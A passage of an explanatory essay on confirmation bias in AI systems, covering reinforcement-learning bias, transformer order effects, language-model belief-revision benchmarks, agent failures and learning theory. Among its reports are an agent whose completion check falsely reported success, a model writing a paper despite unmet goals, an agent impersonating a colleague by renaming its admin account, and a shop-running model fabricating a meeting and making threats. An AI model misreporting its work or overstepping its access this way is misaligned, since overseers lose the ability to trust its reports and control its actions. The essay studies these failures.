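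As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But the method requires reliably detecting agreement and knowing which beliefs are false.

A sycophantic model favours its user's beliefs rather than its own earlier conclusions, but the result could look the same on a warship. If an officer told such a system that the contact was an F-14, it might treat the remark as evidence even when the officer was only repeating a report the system already had.

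### Learning from reward alone

A bias can also develop where no human judges the answers. Psychologists study learning with a simple game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. A standard model of the player keeps an estimate $V$ of what each machine pays and updates it after each outcome $R$:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(R - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ works like the gain in a tracking filter. A confirmatory learner uses a higher rate when an outcome supports its choice (the chosen machine wins or the other one loses) and a lower rate when it counts against that choice.

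In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) found in simulations that a confirmatory learner often earns more than an unbiased one. When the player always picked the machine with the higher estimate, a plain average of past outcomes did best, beating the confirmatory learner by about 0.2%. When choices were partly random, the confirmatory learner won by between 1.6% and 5.5%, depending on how random they were.

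For example, suppose one machine pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the learner's higher learning rate is three times its lower one. If it keeps choosing the better machine, its estimates will settle around 82% and 18%. Both estimates are wrong, but the gap between them is 64 points instead of 20. With a moderate amount of noise (a temperature of 0.2 in the formula Lefebvre and colleagues use), this learner would pick the better machine 96% of the time, compared with 73% for a learner with accurate estimates.

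The same exaggeration can hurt the learner. If it happens to start on the worse machine and keeps choosing it, its estimates will settle around 67% for the worse machine and 33% for the better one. With the same noise, it would then pick the better machine only 16% of the time. Luck or a random choice may eventually correct this false belief, but until then the way it learns maintains the error.

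The asymmetry helps only if the player sees what both machines would have paid, the game lasts more than a few rounds, and the noise isn't so strong that choices are nearly random. If the player sees only the outcome of its own choice, optimism helps at some payout rates and pessimism at others. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* notes that the advantage shrinks when payouts change over time, although Lefebvre and colleagues still found an advantage in their simulations of this case.

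These conditions give little reason to build the bias into a weapon. A computer can compare two numbers exactly, which removes the noise that made the bias useful. Also, once a ship fires, no one can find out what would have happened if it had waited.

Lefebvre and colleagues built the asymmetry into their learners by hand. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, looked for it in systems not designed to have it. They first had a language model, Claude v1.3, play the slot machines and then fitted learning rates to its choices. When it saw only the outcomes of its own choices, the fitted rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse ones. For the machine it had not chosen, the rate was higher for worse-than-expected outcomes. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt said that someone else had played.

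Claude could have picked up this pattern from human text, since people show it too. So Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on the same games, using only reward. These networks had never seen human behaviour, yet they showed all three patterns and played better than both Claude and people.

This is good evidence that the pattern can arise without human examples. It is less clear whether the pattern is a flaw in reasoning. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* points out that, in strict Bayesian terms, confirmation bias would mean reinforcing one's initial beliefs, whereas these learners reinforce their current choice. Training of this kind also tends to produce nearly optimal players. An optimal player that has seen a machine win 20 times out of 24 will rightly stay with it after one loss, but under a simple model with fixed learning rates, this might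 look like ignoring bad news. Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process could explain the fitted rates, and they leave open whether the asymmetry persists in tasks where it does harm.

### The order of the reports

The design of a network can cause errors before it has learned anything. The *Salamandra Technical Report* gives an example from the step that turns text into units a network can use. One common way of standardising characters would turn 2³ into a 2 followed by an ordinary 3. Because Salamandra splits numbers into digits, it would have received the same input for 2³ as for 23. Training could not have taught it to tell the two apart from the input alone, and its developers chose a different standard.

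Order effects have a less obvious cause. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether a crew hears about the military code or the climb first, but a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, may give different answers. It represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list using the lists for other pieces. In the standard design for generating text, which Salamandra uses, the update can use only the piece itself and those before it.

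An untrained toy version with two layers shows what this can do. Suppose it receives reports A, B and C, and each position simply averages everything it is allowed to draw on:

| Position | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All A | All A |
| 2 | 1/2 A, 1/2 B | 3/4 A, 1/4 B |
| 3 | 1/3 A, 1/3 B, 1/3 C | 11/18 A, 5/18 B, 2/18 C |

The network's output is read from the last position, where the first report now counts for 61%, the second for 28% and the third for 11%. The first report gets the most weight because it reaches the last position by more routes, directly and through the other two. If every position could draw on all three reports, each report would count for a third. The toy network therefore gives too much weight to early evidence, like someone who settles on an answer too soon, even though it has no training data, reward or emotion.

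Real transformers are more complicated because they learn how much each piece should draw on the others and also encode position. Salamandra encodes position with a method that makes the connection between two pieces depend on how far apart they are, which may favour recent text instead. Training can strengthen or remove an order effect, and the training text has its own patterns, such as news articles that put the main point first. It is therefore hard to say how much of an order effect in a finished model comes from the design.

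An order effect is easier to test for than to explain, because a tester can shuffle the reports and see whether the answer changes. Schubert and colleagues randomised the order in which their prompts named the two slot machines, presumably for this reason. In the toy network, averaging three runs in which each report takes each position once gives every report a weight of one third, which removes the order effect. A real network does more than add up its inputs, so averaging over different orders may reduce the effect without producing the answer that Bayes' rule requires.

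## Do current AI systems favour what they already believe?

Most of the language models that researchers have tested favour what they already believe, but how strongly depends on the test, and the tests measure different things. On a quiz about everyday decisions, GPT-4.1 gave the answer typical of confirmation bias less than 1% of the time. In an exercise where a new fact overturned a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had just reached, in more than 96% of cases the model failed to correct itself.

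### Searching for evidence

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of the 2-4-6 task. Each game starts with three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as −27, 8, 27 for "all cube numbers". The model guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, learns whether they fit the hidden rule, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. At least four rules fit the starting numbers, so the first guess is often wrong. Each model played 80 games.

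The researchers call a test compatible if the proposed numbers fit the model's current guess, and incompatible otherwise. They divide the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones. A low ratio means most of the model's tests would get a "yes" if its guess were right.

The study tested eight models, three of them both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before it answers. The ratio was below 1 in all eleven set-ups, from 0.14 to 0.72. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rule most often, in 73% of games, and had a ratio of 0.66. GPT-4o found it in 11% and had a ratio of 0.25.

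Set-ups with higher ratios tended to find more rules, which suggests that confirmation bias was holding the others back. But the models that played both ways don't fit this pattern:

| | Rules found, no thinking | Ratio, no thinking | Rules found, thinking | Ratio, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |

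Thinking made all three models more successful but less likely to test against their own guess. It must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bias, because a test that fits a guess can still refute it if the guess is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, but some are very narrow. Only nine of the 200 whole numbers allowed are cubes, so only about one set of three in 11,000 fits the rule "all cube numbers". A model that guessed "at least one odd number" when this was the rule could refute its guess with almost any set containing an odd number. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by concentrating on games where the hidden rule is broader than the guess, as in Wason's original.

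Wason's original results allow a rough comparison with people. Of his 29 participants, 21 eventually found the rule, six of them at the first attempt. Those six had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. Most of the models are closer to the second group. But Wason's participants chose when to announce a guess and learned whether it was right, whereas the models had to guess every round, got no feedback on their guesses, and received credit if any guess was right.

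Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One asks the player to find two rules, one for sets that fit and one for sets that don't. The other tells the player to pick a feature of the previous set and try its opposite. According to the paper, such instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. These figures match the results for the six set-ups with thinking, averaged over the two instructions. Across all eleven set-ups, the models found about 32% of the rules without help, 41% when told to think in opposites, and 37% when told to look for two rules. In the set-ups without thinking, looking for two rules lowered the average from 19% to 13%.

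The "opposites" instruction also includes explicit advice to test sets that contradict the model's current idea. A model that does better after this advice can evidently use the right method but doesn't do so unprompted.

The researchers recorded games that Qwen3 models played under the "opposites" instruction, then trained models on those games to propose the same tests without the instruction. A model trained on its own recorded games did about as well without the instruction as it had with it. The 8B model nearly tripled its success rate after training on the 32B model's recorded games.

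Some of this carried over to other tasks. In one, the player has to work out which objects switch on a machine. The trained models did better than the untrained ones but worse than models that simply received the instruction. In another, the researchers told models that their answers to hard mathematics problems were wrong and let them retry up to five times. The trained 8B model eventually solved 60% of one set of problems, against 33% for the untrained version. For the 32B model the figures were 80% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Retrying tests confirmation bias only loosely, because the model is told that it is wrong and doesn't have to discover it.

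### Changing an answer

A crew that has already identified an aircraft faces the different problem of what to do with a report that doesn't fit. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this with puzzles about invented things, so that a model can't rely on facts it has memorised. In a simplified example, the model is told that blims usually glow and that Tavo is a blim, so it should conclude that Tavo glows. It then learns that wet blims don't glow and that Tavo is wet, so it should now conclude that Tavo doesn't glow.

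After each new fact, the researchers ask the model whether the conclusion holds. For cases where it has just answered yes, they compare its accuracy when the next fact supports the conclusion with its accuracy when the next fact defeats it, and call the difference the bias gap. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without thinking, on two kinds of puzzle. One uses general rules with exceptions, as in the example, and the other uses properties that pass down a hierarchy of categories.

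| | Gap, rules with exceptions | Gap, hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle, but its size varied widely. On rules with exceptions, Qwen3-32B with thinking had a significant gap of less than one percentage point. At the other extreme, GPT-5.1 was right only 3.5% of the time on those puzzles when a fact defeated its conclusion.

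Sadhu and colleagues conclude that thinking suppresses the bias. The two versions of Qwen3-32B are good evidence for this, but they are the only direct comparison. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, yet its gap on rules with exceptions is among the largest in the study.

Whether the gap measures confirmation bias is also debatable. In the cases compared, the model has just said yes, so it should say yes again after a supporting fact and no after a defeating one. A program that always repeated its last answer would therefore have a gap of 1, but so would a program that always said yes. The first would be neglecting evidence, while the second would have a different fault. The comparison doesn't include cases in which the model had said no and then learned something that called for a yes, which would have helped to distinguish the two.

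Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models, after each fact, whether it strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95% of the defeating facts as weakening it, but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20% of the time. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 85% and 15%. The researchers describe these models as knowing the answer without giving it.

A more charitable reading is that evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it. If the probability that Tavo glows falls from 95% to 70%, "weakened" and "yes" are both correct. But the puzzles follow a formal logic in which an exception defeats a rule completely, and some models may not have adopted that convention. Their error would then be a failure to follow the rules of the exercise, though their answers would look the same as a failure to revise a belief.

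The order of the questions also mattered a great deal. Normally the models answered the question about the conclusion first. When the researchers reversed the order, Gemma-4-31B recognised only 26% of the defeating facts as weakening, down from 97%. Another Gemma model's gap rose from about zero to 0.26. So a model may look unbiased only because of the order of the questions.

The order of the evidence has a similar effect in persuasion games where models decide whether to convict. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models discounted weak evidence when it came late and contradicted a commitment based on earlier, stronger evidence. Under Bayes' rule the order shouldn't matter, but it did even when the models were told to follow that rule.

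### Reasoning towards the first answer

If thinking helps some models to change their answers, one might hope that a longer chain of thought generally makes a model more open to being wrong. He and colleagues found the opposite tendency. They had six models reason step by step about three kinds of question: forecasts of events, opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated how strongly it favoured a claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the results:

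$$\text{change in belief} = M \times \text{starting belief} + \text{constant}$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score, which should be about zero by the martingale property. A positive score indicates belief entrenchment, a tendency to update towards the side the model already favours, whatever the evidence. If $M$ is 0.1, a model that starts at 90% will move four percentage points further up, on average, than a model that starts at 50%.

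The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for conference papers and 0.10 for opinions. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect can add up over several steps. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no special instructions. In the forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero tended to be less accurate.

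When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, 12 of the 18 scores were slightly negative, and none differed significantly from zero. So generating more text does not inevitably cause the entrenchment.

These scores all measure the confidence expressed in the text. People often write cautiously at first and state their view plainly at the end. A model that imitated this style would seem to grow more confident, and so get a positive score, even if nothing else about it had changed. Rating errors have the opposite effect. If GPT-4o happens to rate a model's starting belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, which makes the slope more negative. The true tendency could therefore be weaker or stronger than the scores suggest. Two people who repeated some of the ratings agreed well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but each covered only about 20 problems.

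In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured a model's starting belief without relying on what it writes. They used the probability the model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question before it reasons. The belief is strong if nearly all the probability is on one option. This method requires access to a model's internal probabilities, and they used three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

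They looked most closely at one of these, Mistral-7B, using common-sense questions. When its starting belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options, and was more likely to end with the answer it started with. It was also slightly less accurate with reasoning (69%) than without (71%).

Wan and colleagues also gave one model the reasoning of another, in cases where that reasoning contained enough information to support an answer other than the receiving model's first choice. The receiving model adopted that answer in 38% to 51% of cases when its own belief was strong, and in 57% to 83% when it was weak.

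This shows that a strong belief affects both how a model writes an argument and how it uses one. But a confident reader should be harder to persuade. The researchers scored whether the reader followed the argument, not whether it was correct, so some of the apparent stubbornness may have been justified.

### A quiz on eight biases

The broadest study of the question found the least confirmation bias. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases, using 220 scenarios they wrote with psychologists. They varied the details of each scenario and how much guidance came with it, and collected about 2.9 million responses.

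Averaged over all eight biases, models gave biased answers between 17.8% of the time (OpenAI's o4-mini) and 57.3% (the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters). Confirmation bias was the rarest of the eight at every level of guidance, with the models averaging between 10% and 13% depending on the level. It appeared in 0.8% of GPT-4.1's responses, 2.8% of o4-mini's, 13.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 60% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's.

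Larger models generally did better, though most of the improvement came below 32 billion parameters. Size is a more plausible explanation than age, because the study did not follow one kind of model over many generations.

The quiz may make models look better than they are. Each scenario is short and puts the belief, the contrary evidence and the options side by side. In one, someone thinks they have flu, but their doctor says that it might be strep throat and that it is too early to tell. The biased answer is to ask for flu medicine, which a model can avoid by recognising the question as a test of bias. The scoring is also generous, because an answer unrelated to the bias counts as resisting it. However, asking for flu medicine may be reasonable if flu is still more likely, so some "biased" answers could be defensible.

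In the other experiments, a model has to form its own belief and then notice for itself evidence against it. This is much closer to what a lookout does. Good results on the quiz therefore give little reason to expect good results in these experiments.

Few of these studies help with Arkin's comparison between robots and people. Sadhu and colleagues had no human participants. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain, who gave their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. But the models' task was to predict the people's answers. The models predicted more frequent and smaller changes of opinion than people made, which shows how models imitate people but not whether they are less stubborn than people themselves.

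### The newest models

None of the experiments so far included the leading models of late 2026. Most of the evidence about those models comes from agents, models that use tools and take many steps to complete a task.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents running on models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers took scientific problems with data attached and either removed the evidence for the correct answer or changed the data to support a different one. An agent that relied on the data should then have answered differently or said it could no longer tell.

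After the researchers removed the evidence, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the available credit because they gave the original answer anyway, even though their reasoning showed they had noticed the evidence was missing. They also often kept their answer when the evidence was reversed.

Some of this could be reasonable distrust of data that contradict well-established biology. But in most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a conflict, and it can't weigh a conflict it hasn't noticed. The tests of the Claude agents were small, with three attempts at each of 18 problems in one set and four in another.

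In *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents worked on open research problems, and every submission was incomplete or fell short of the standard scientists had set. One recurring fault was that agents accepted results despite contrary evidence. For example, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check whether it had finished all its experiments, but based it on an incomplete list, so the program reported success while four runs were missing. This is one-sided testing, because the check could not have revealed that the list was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had not met its scientific objectives but wrote its paper anyway.

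The second case is harder to classify because confirmation bias would require an inaccurate assessment of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol's output had described the problem correctly, so the model may have assessed the work accurately but failed to act on that assessment.

Models also seem to differ in how often they fail this way. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) compares how well Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 discover the laws of unfamiliar worlds. Opus 4.7 came across or produced a contradiction and did nothing about it in eight of its failed runs, compared with two for GPT-5.5. But Opus 4.7 also failed more often overall, so it had more failed runs in which this could happen. In one group of tests, it passed 45% and GPT-5.5 passed 64%.

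*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that AI agents left evidence unused in 60% of the records of their work on tasks that required testing hypotheses. Only 26% of all records showed an agent revising a belief because something had refuted it. This low rate may overstate the problem, since an agent whose hypothesis was right would have had nothing to revise. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the steps in these records.

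Newer models can do more, but there is no clear evidence that they have overcome this bias. To find out, someone would have to give the same test to several generations of models. Even within one test, GPT-5.1 had a much larger gap on rules with exceptions than the older Llama models did, so the newest model isn't always the least biased.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that agents investigating a problem usually encounter the evidence that would settle it but often fail to act on it. The researchers took 43 real investigations, nearly all by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut each one off just before the diagnosis. They had seven models read the same records, starting with a single experiment and building up to the whole log. This design distinguishes failing to collect the evidence from failing to use it, which look the same from outside.

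### Long tasks

The nearest thing to scenario fulfillment in a language model is an agent that forms a false picture early in a long task and then acts on it for hours. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It went wrong as follows:

1. The agent was using the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking for Alex in the directory, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner".
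2. It sent its question to a different colleague, addressing the message to Alex.
3. It waited for a reply. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting.

The record contained two observations that showed the mistake, but the agent never responded to them. It behaved as if it believed it had asked Alex, but the record doesn't show whether anything in its processing deserves to be called a belief about Alex or whether it had just fallen into repeating the same report.

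Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases (about 60 runs) no agent acted on it. The original mistake typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

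These numbers do not measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence, because the sample includes only failed runs. An agent that noticed its mistake and recovered would probably have succeeded, so its run would not be in the sample. Claude, a language model, also identified the errors and the evidence against them after reading the whole record. Evidence that is obvious to someone who knows how a run ended can be much less obvious during it.

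Some of the agents' apparent failures had other causes. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who judged those runs by their answers might have wrongly blamed an agent's false belief.

Two other studies have named the pattern. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) uses the term "belief inertia" for when an agent in a simulated environment expects an action to work and carries on as if it had, even though its observations show otherwise. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) attributes some failures to confirmation bias, because agents treat their own intermediate results as proof that their assumptions were right. This explanation is plausible, but the failures would look much the same if an agent had simply lost track of an old assumption.

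Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how such an error can sustain itself. A developer had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue. The model can't process a whole game at once, so the software gave it a running summary of its goals and progress. When a false statement got into the summary, which Google calls "context poisoning", the model read it again at every later step. The error could take a very long time to undo, and the model could become fixed on an impossible goal. It once spent hours looking for an item that exists only in a later remake of the game.

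This resembles the mistake of counting one code report three times, since each reading of the summary only repeats an earlier statement. The search for the missing item also began with a fact about a different game, much as an officer might apply the lessons of one incident to another.

*Project Vend* (2025), by Anthropic and Andon Labs, describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The model claimed to have discussed restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed, its replies became hostile and it threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and a tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security team.

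On 1 April, the model recorded in its notes a meeting that never took place. In the notes, security staff told it that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that, it went back to normal.

The imaginary meeting is a good example of an excuse invented after the fact. Oddly, this one helped the model give up a false claim instead of keeping it. Anthropic says it isn't clear why the episode began or how the model recovered. The model's messages would have looked the same whether it had concluded that it was a person or was continuing a story about a human shopkeeper, as a system trained to predict text might do.

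### What counts as a machine's belief?

The studies use "belief" to mean different things. Jhaveri and colleagues use it for the rule a model states, Sadhu and colleagues for the model's last answer, He and colleagues for the confidence a reader finds in its text, and Wan and colleagues for the probability it gives to an option. These can differ, since a model may give an option a 60% probability and then write about it as though there were no doubt.

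Researchers can test whether a machine misuses evidence by choosing and stating a single measure, then comparing how it changes with how it should change. But a result for one measure may not hold for another. For example, the finding that models write with growing confidence doesn't show that their internal probabilities are drifting too.

Familiarity with the tests is a smaller problem than it might seem, because recognising a test should make a model look less biased than it is. Models have surely read about the famous 2-4-6 task, including the advice to look for counterexamples. Jhaveri and colleagues changed the numbers and rules but kept much of Wason's wording, and the models still preferred tests that fitted their guesses. The puzzles with invented words are harder to recognise, and most models did badly on those too.

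Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem, because it means a model has no single level of bias. Swapping two questions was enough to create a gap in a model that had seemed to have none. To find out how a machine will behave on a ship, a tester has to use the questions, order and format it will be given there.

The tester also has to measure the output that determines what the system does. GPT-5-mini could usually identify a fact that weakened its conclusion, but it usually kept the conclusion. If a program on a warship did the same, it would report that an aircraft's steady climb counted against an attack but keep the label "hostile". An officer who read the report might be reassured, but it would not affect a weapon whose software used only the label.

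## Is a reasoner without any bias possible?

Better engineering may remove some of the faults in current models, but several mathematical results seem to show that every possible reasoner, including any robot, must be biased. Whether these results undermine Arkin's claim depends on the kind of bias each one concerns.

### Why a learner needs assumptions

*The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) argues that a learner cannot generalise without inductive bias, which here means some preference among rules that fit the examples equally well.

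Suppose a program learns to label aircraft as hostile or civil from three facts: whether the aircraft is climbing, whether it is in an air corridor, and whether it sends a military code. These facts can combine in eight ways. The program's training data covers seven of them, and in those cases every aircraft with a military code was hostile and every other aircraft was civil. The missing combination is an aircraft that sends a military code while climbing in a corridor.

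Two rules fit all the program's data. One classifies every aircraft with a military code as hostile. The other does too, except when the aircraft is climbing in a corridor. The rules differ only on that case, which is missing from the data, so the data give no reason to prefer either one.

The problem is the same if the program has seen fewer cases. There are 256 possible rules for labelling the eight combinations. For any combination the program hasn't seen, each rule has a counterpart that differs only on that combination. If the program treats all 256 rules as equally likely, it can't learn anything about unseen combinations from the ones it has seen, and will give each unseen one a 50% chance of being hostile.

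A program that preferred shorter rules would classify the missing case as hostile. Flight 655 would have looked like this case to anyone who had the correct altitude but believed the false code, so the program would have given the wrong answer. It would have given the right answer with a different preference, but it couldn't have learned either preference from its seven examples.

### No free lunch

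In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems about learning algorithms. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, based only on earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. Averaged over all eight histories, every method is therefore right half the time, even one that always expects the opposite of what happened the day before.

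Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". But this average weights every history equally, which critics said amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all eight histories are equally likely, the chance of a third tasty breakfast is still 50% after two tasty ones. No method can do better than guessing in such a world, because the past contains no information about the future.

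Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers different weights has to justify them, and that as many sets of weights favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert is the one who has to justify using equal weights, or assigning probabilities to possible worlds at all, and they find that he hasn't done so. They keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on the weights: any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

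*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes an algorithm's performance as the inner product of two lists, which is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Each list has an entry for every rule that might be true. Roughly, an algorithm performs well when it favours the rules that tend to be true where people use it.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary learning algorithms match the real world fairly well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that could produce them. Random data are almost never compressible. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be produced by a program 20 or more binary digits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets are highly compressible because they contain patterns.

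Neural networks also seem to be biased toward simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays as pictures, and found that networks designed for images could still generalise from them. GPT-3, an early language model, was biased toward simple number sequences, and so were untrained networks of the same design. A single inductive bias can therefore work for many real problems.

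This evidence comes from datasets that people have already collected. Expecting the same of future problems assumes that they will resemble past ones, an assumption David Hume questioned in the eighteenth century. Simplicity may not provide an independent justification either. *Sterkenburg argues universal method of prediction is impossible*, a news item from CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, reports Sterkenburg's conclusion that one well-known attempt to justify a preference for simple explanations by their compressibility fails.

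Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a more modest justification. Most standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of assumptions about the problem. Mathematicians can prove that an algorithm does well if its model is right, without proving anything about the universe in general. An engineer would then have to defend only her assumptions about aircraft. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that she would need further assumptions to do that, but she could at least examine them one at a time.

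The no-free-lunch theorems don't show that every learner neglects contrary evidence. In the world that Wolpert's average describes, past cases have a likelihood ratio of 1 for any question about an unseen case, so a learner that ignored them would neglect nothing relevant. The theorems therefore don't settle whether a machine would ignore relevant evidence in a world that contains some.

### Priors that evidence can't move

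If the prior odds of a hypothesis are zero, no likelihood ratio can raise them, because zero times any number is zero. A program that assigned zero probability to an aircraft being an airliner would never conclude that it was one, however many reports it received.

Very small odds are different, because evidence can still overcome them. If a hypothesis starts with odds of one to a billion, nine independent observations that each favour it by a factor of 10 will bring the odds to even, and a tenth will make them 10 to 1 in its favour. The program might seem dogmatic to an onlooker through the first eight observations, even though it would be giving each one its full weight.

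A program can also reach zero by accident. A computer's usual format for decimal numbers can't represent a positive number much smaller than $10^{-324}$. If the odds of a hypothesis start even and fall a hundredfold with each report, the computer will round them to exactly zero at the 162nd report, and no later evidence can raise them. Programmers avoid this by storing the logarithms of the odds.

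By the standard of Bayes' rule, these programs don't have confirmation bias, because they don't neglect or distort evidence. Their mistake is in the prior, or in how the computer stores it. But a robot that can't consider the right answer is dangerous even if it weighs every report correctly.

### When the truth isn't on the list

Designers can avoid giving zero probability to any hypothesis on their list, but they can't list every hypothesis that might be true. If the true hypothesis isn't on the list, the model is misspecified, and more evidence can make a program more confident in a false answer.

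Suppose a program considers only two kinds of aircraft, airliners and attackers. An airliner is climbing on 90% of radar sweeps and an attacker on 30%. The aircraft it is tracking is a patrol plane, which the program doesn't consider and which is climbing on 60% of sweeps. (The numbers are invented, and the sweeps are independent.) If the program starts with even odds and sees 60 climbs in 100 sweeps, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 150,000 to 1 that the aircraft is an attacker. Sixty is halfway between 30 and 90, and neither explanation fits well, but an airliner is even less likely to fail to climb 40 times than an attacker is to climb 60 times.

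*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian reasoner's probability concentrates around the available hypotheses that are closest to the truth. Closest here means having the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one hypothesis predicts data that another produces.

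If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the reasoner may never settle on one. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the probability concentrates on a set of hypotheses but need not converge on any one of them. For example, suppose a program considers only two hypotheses, that an aircraft climbs 30% of the time or 70% of the time, and the true figure is 50%. After 100 sweeps, the numbers of climbs and other readings will typically differ by about ten, which gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of one of the two false hypotheses. With more sweeps, the difference will reverse, and the odds will favour the other hypothesis just as strongly.

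Things can get more complicated when the reasoner also acts, because its actions affect what it observes. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that such an agent's actions do not always settle.

The filter that assumed level flight, and so missed a steady climb, was a practical case of misspecification. These reasoners all apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule only compares the hypotheses it is given. A program needs a separate check to detect that all of them fit poorly. In the patrol plane example, 100 sweeps of an attacker should produce about 30 climbs, give or take five, and 100 sweeps of an airliner about 90, give or take three. Sixty climbs would be extremely unlikely for either. A program that made this comparison could report that the aircraft fit neither hypothesis, though it still couldn't identify the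 aircraft.

### An ideal agent that never tests its belief

In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealised agent that, roughly speaking, considers every environment a computer program could produce. It gives each environment a prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is a useful test of whether unlimited computation would be enough to solve the problem of missing hypotheses.

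It isn't. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI can have a "dogmatic prior" that makes it follow almost any fixed policy and never try an alternative. The construction works like this:

1. Choose a policy, which is a complete plan for how to act.
2. Add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever if it ever deviates.
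3. Give this threatening environment most of the prior probability.

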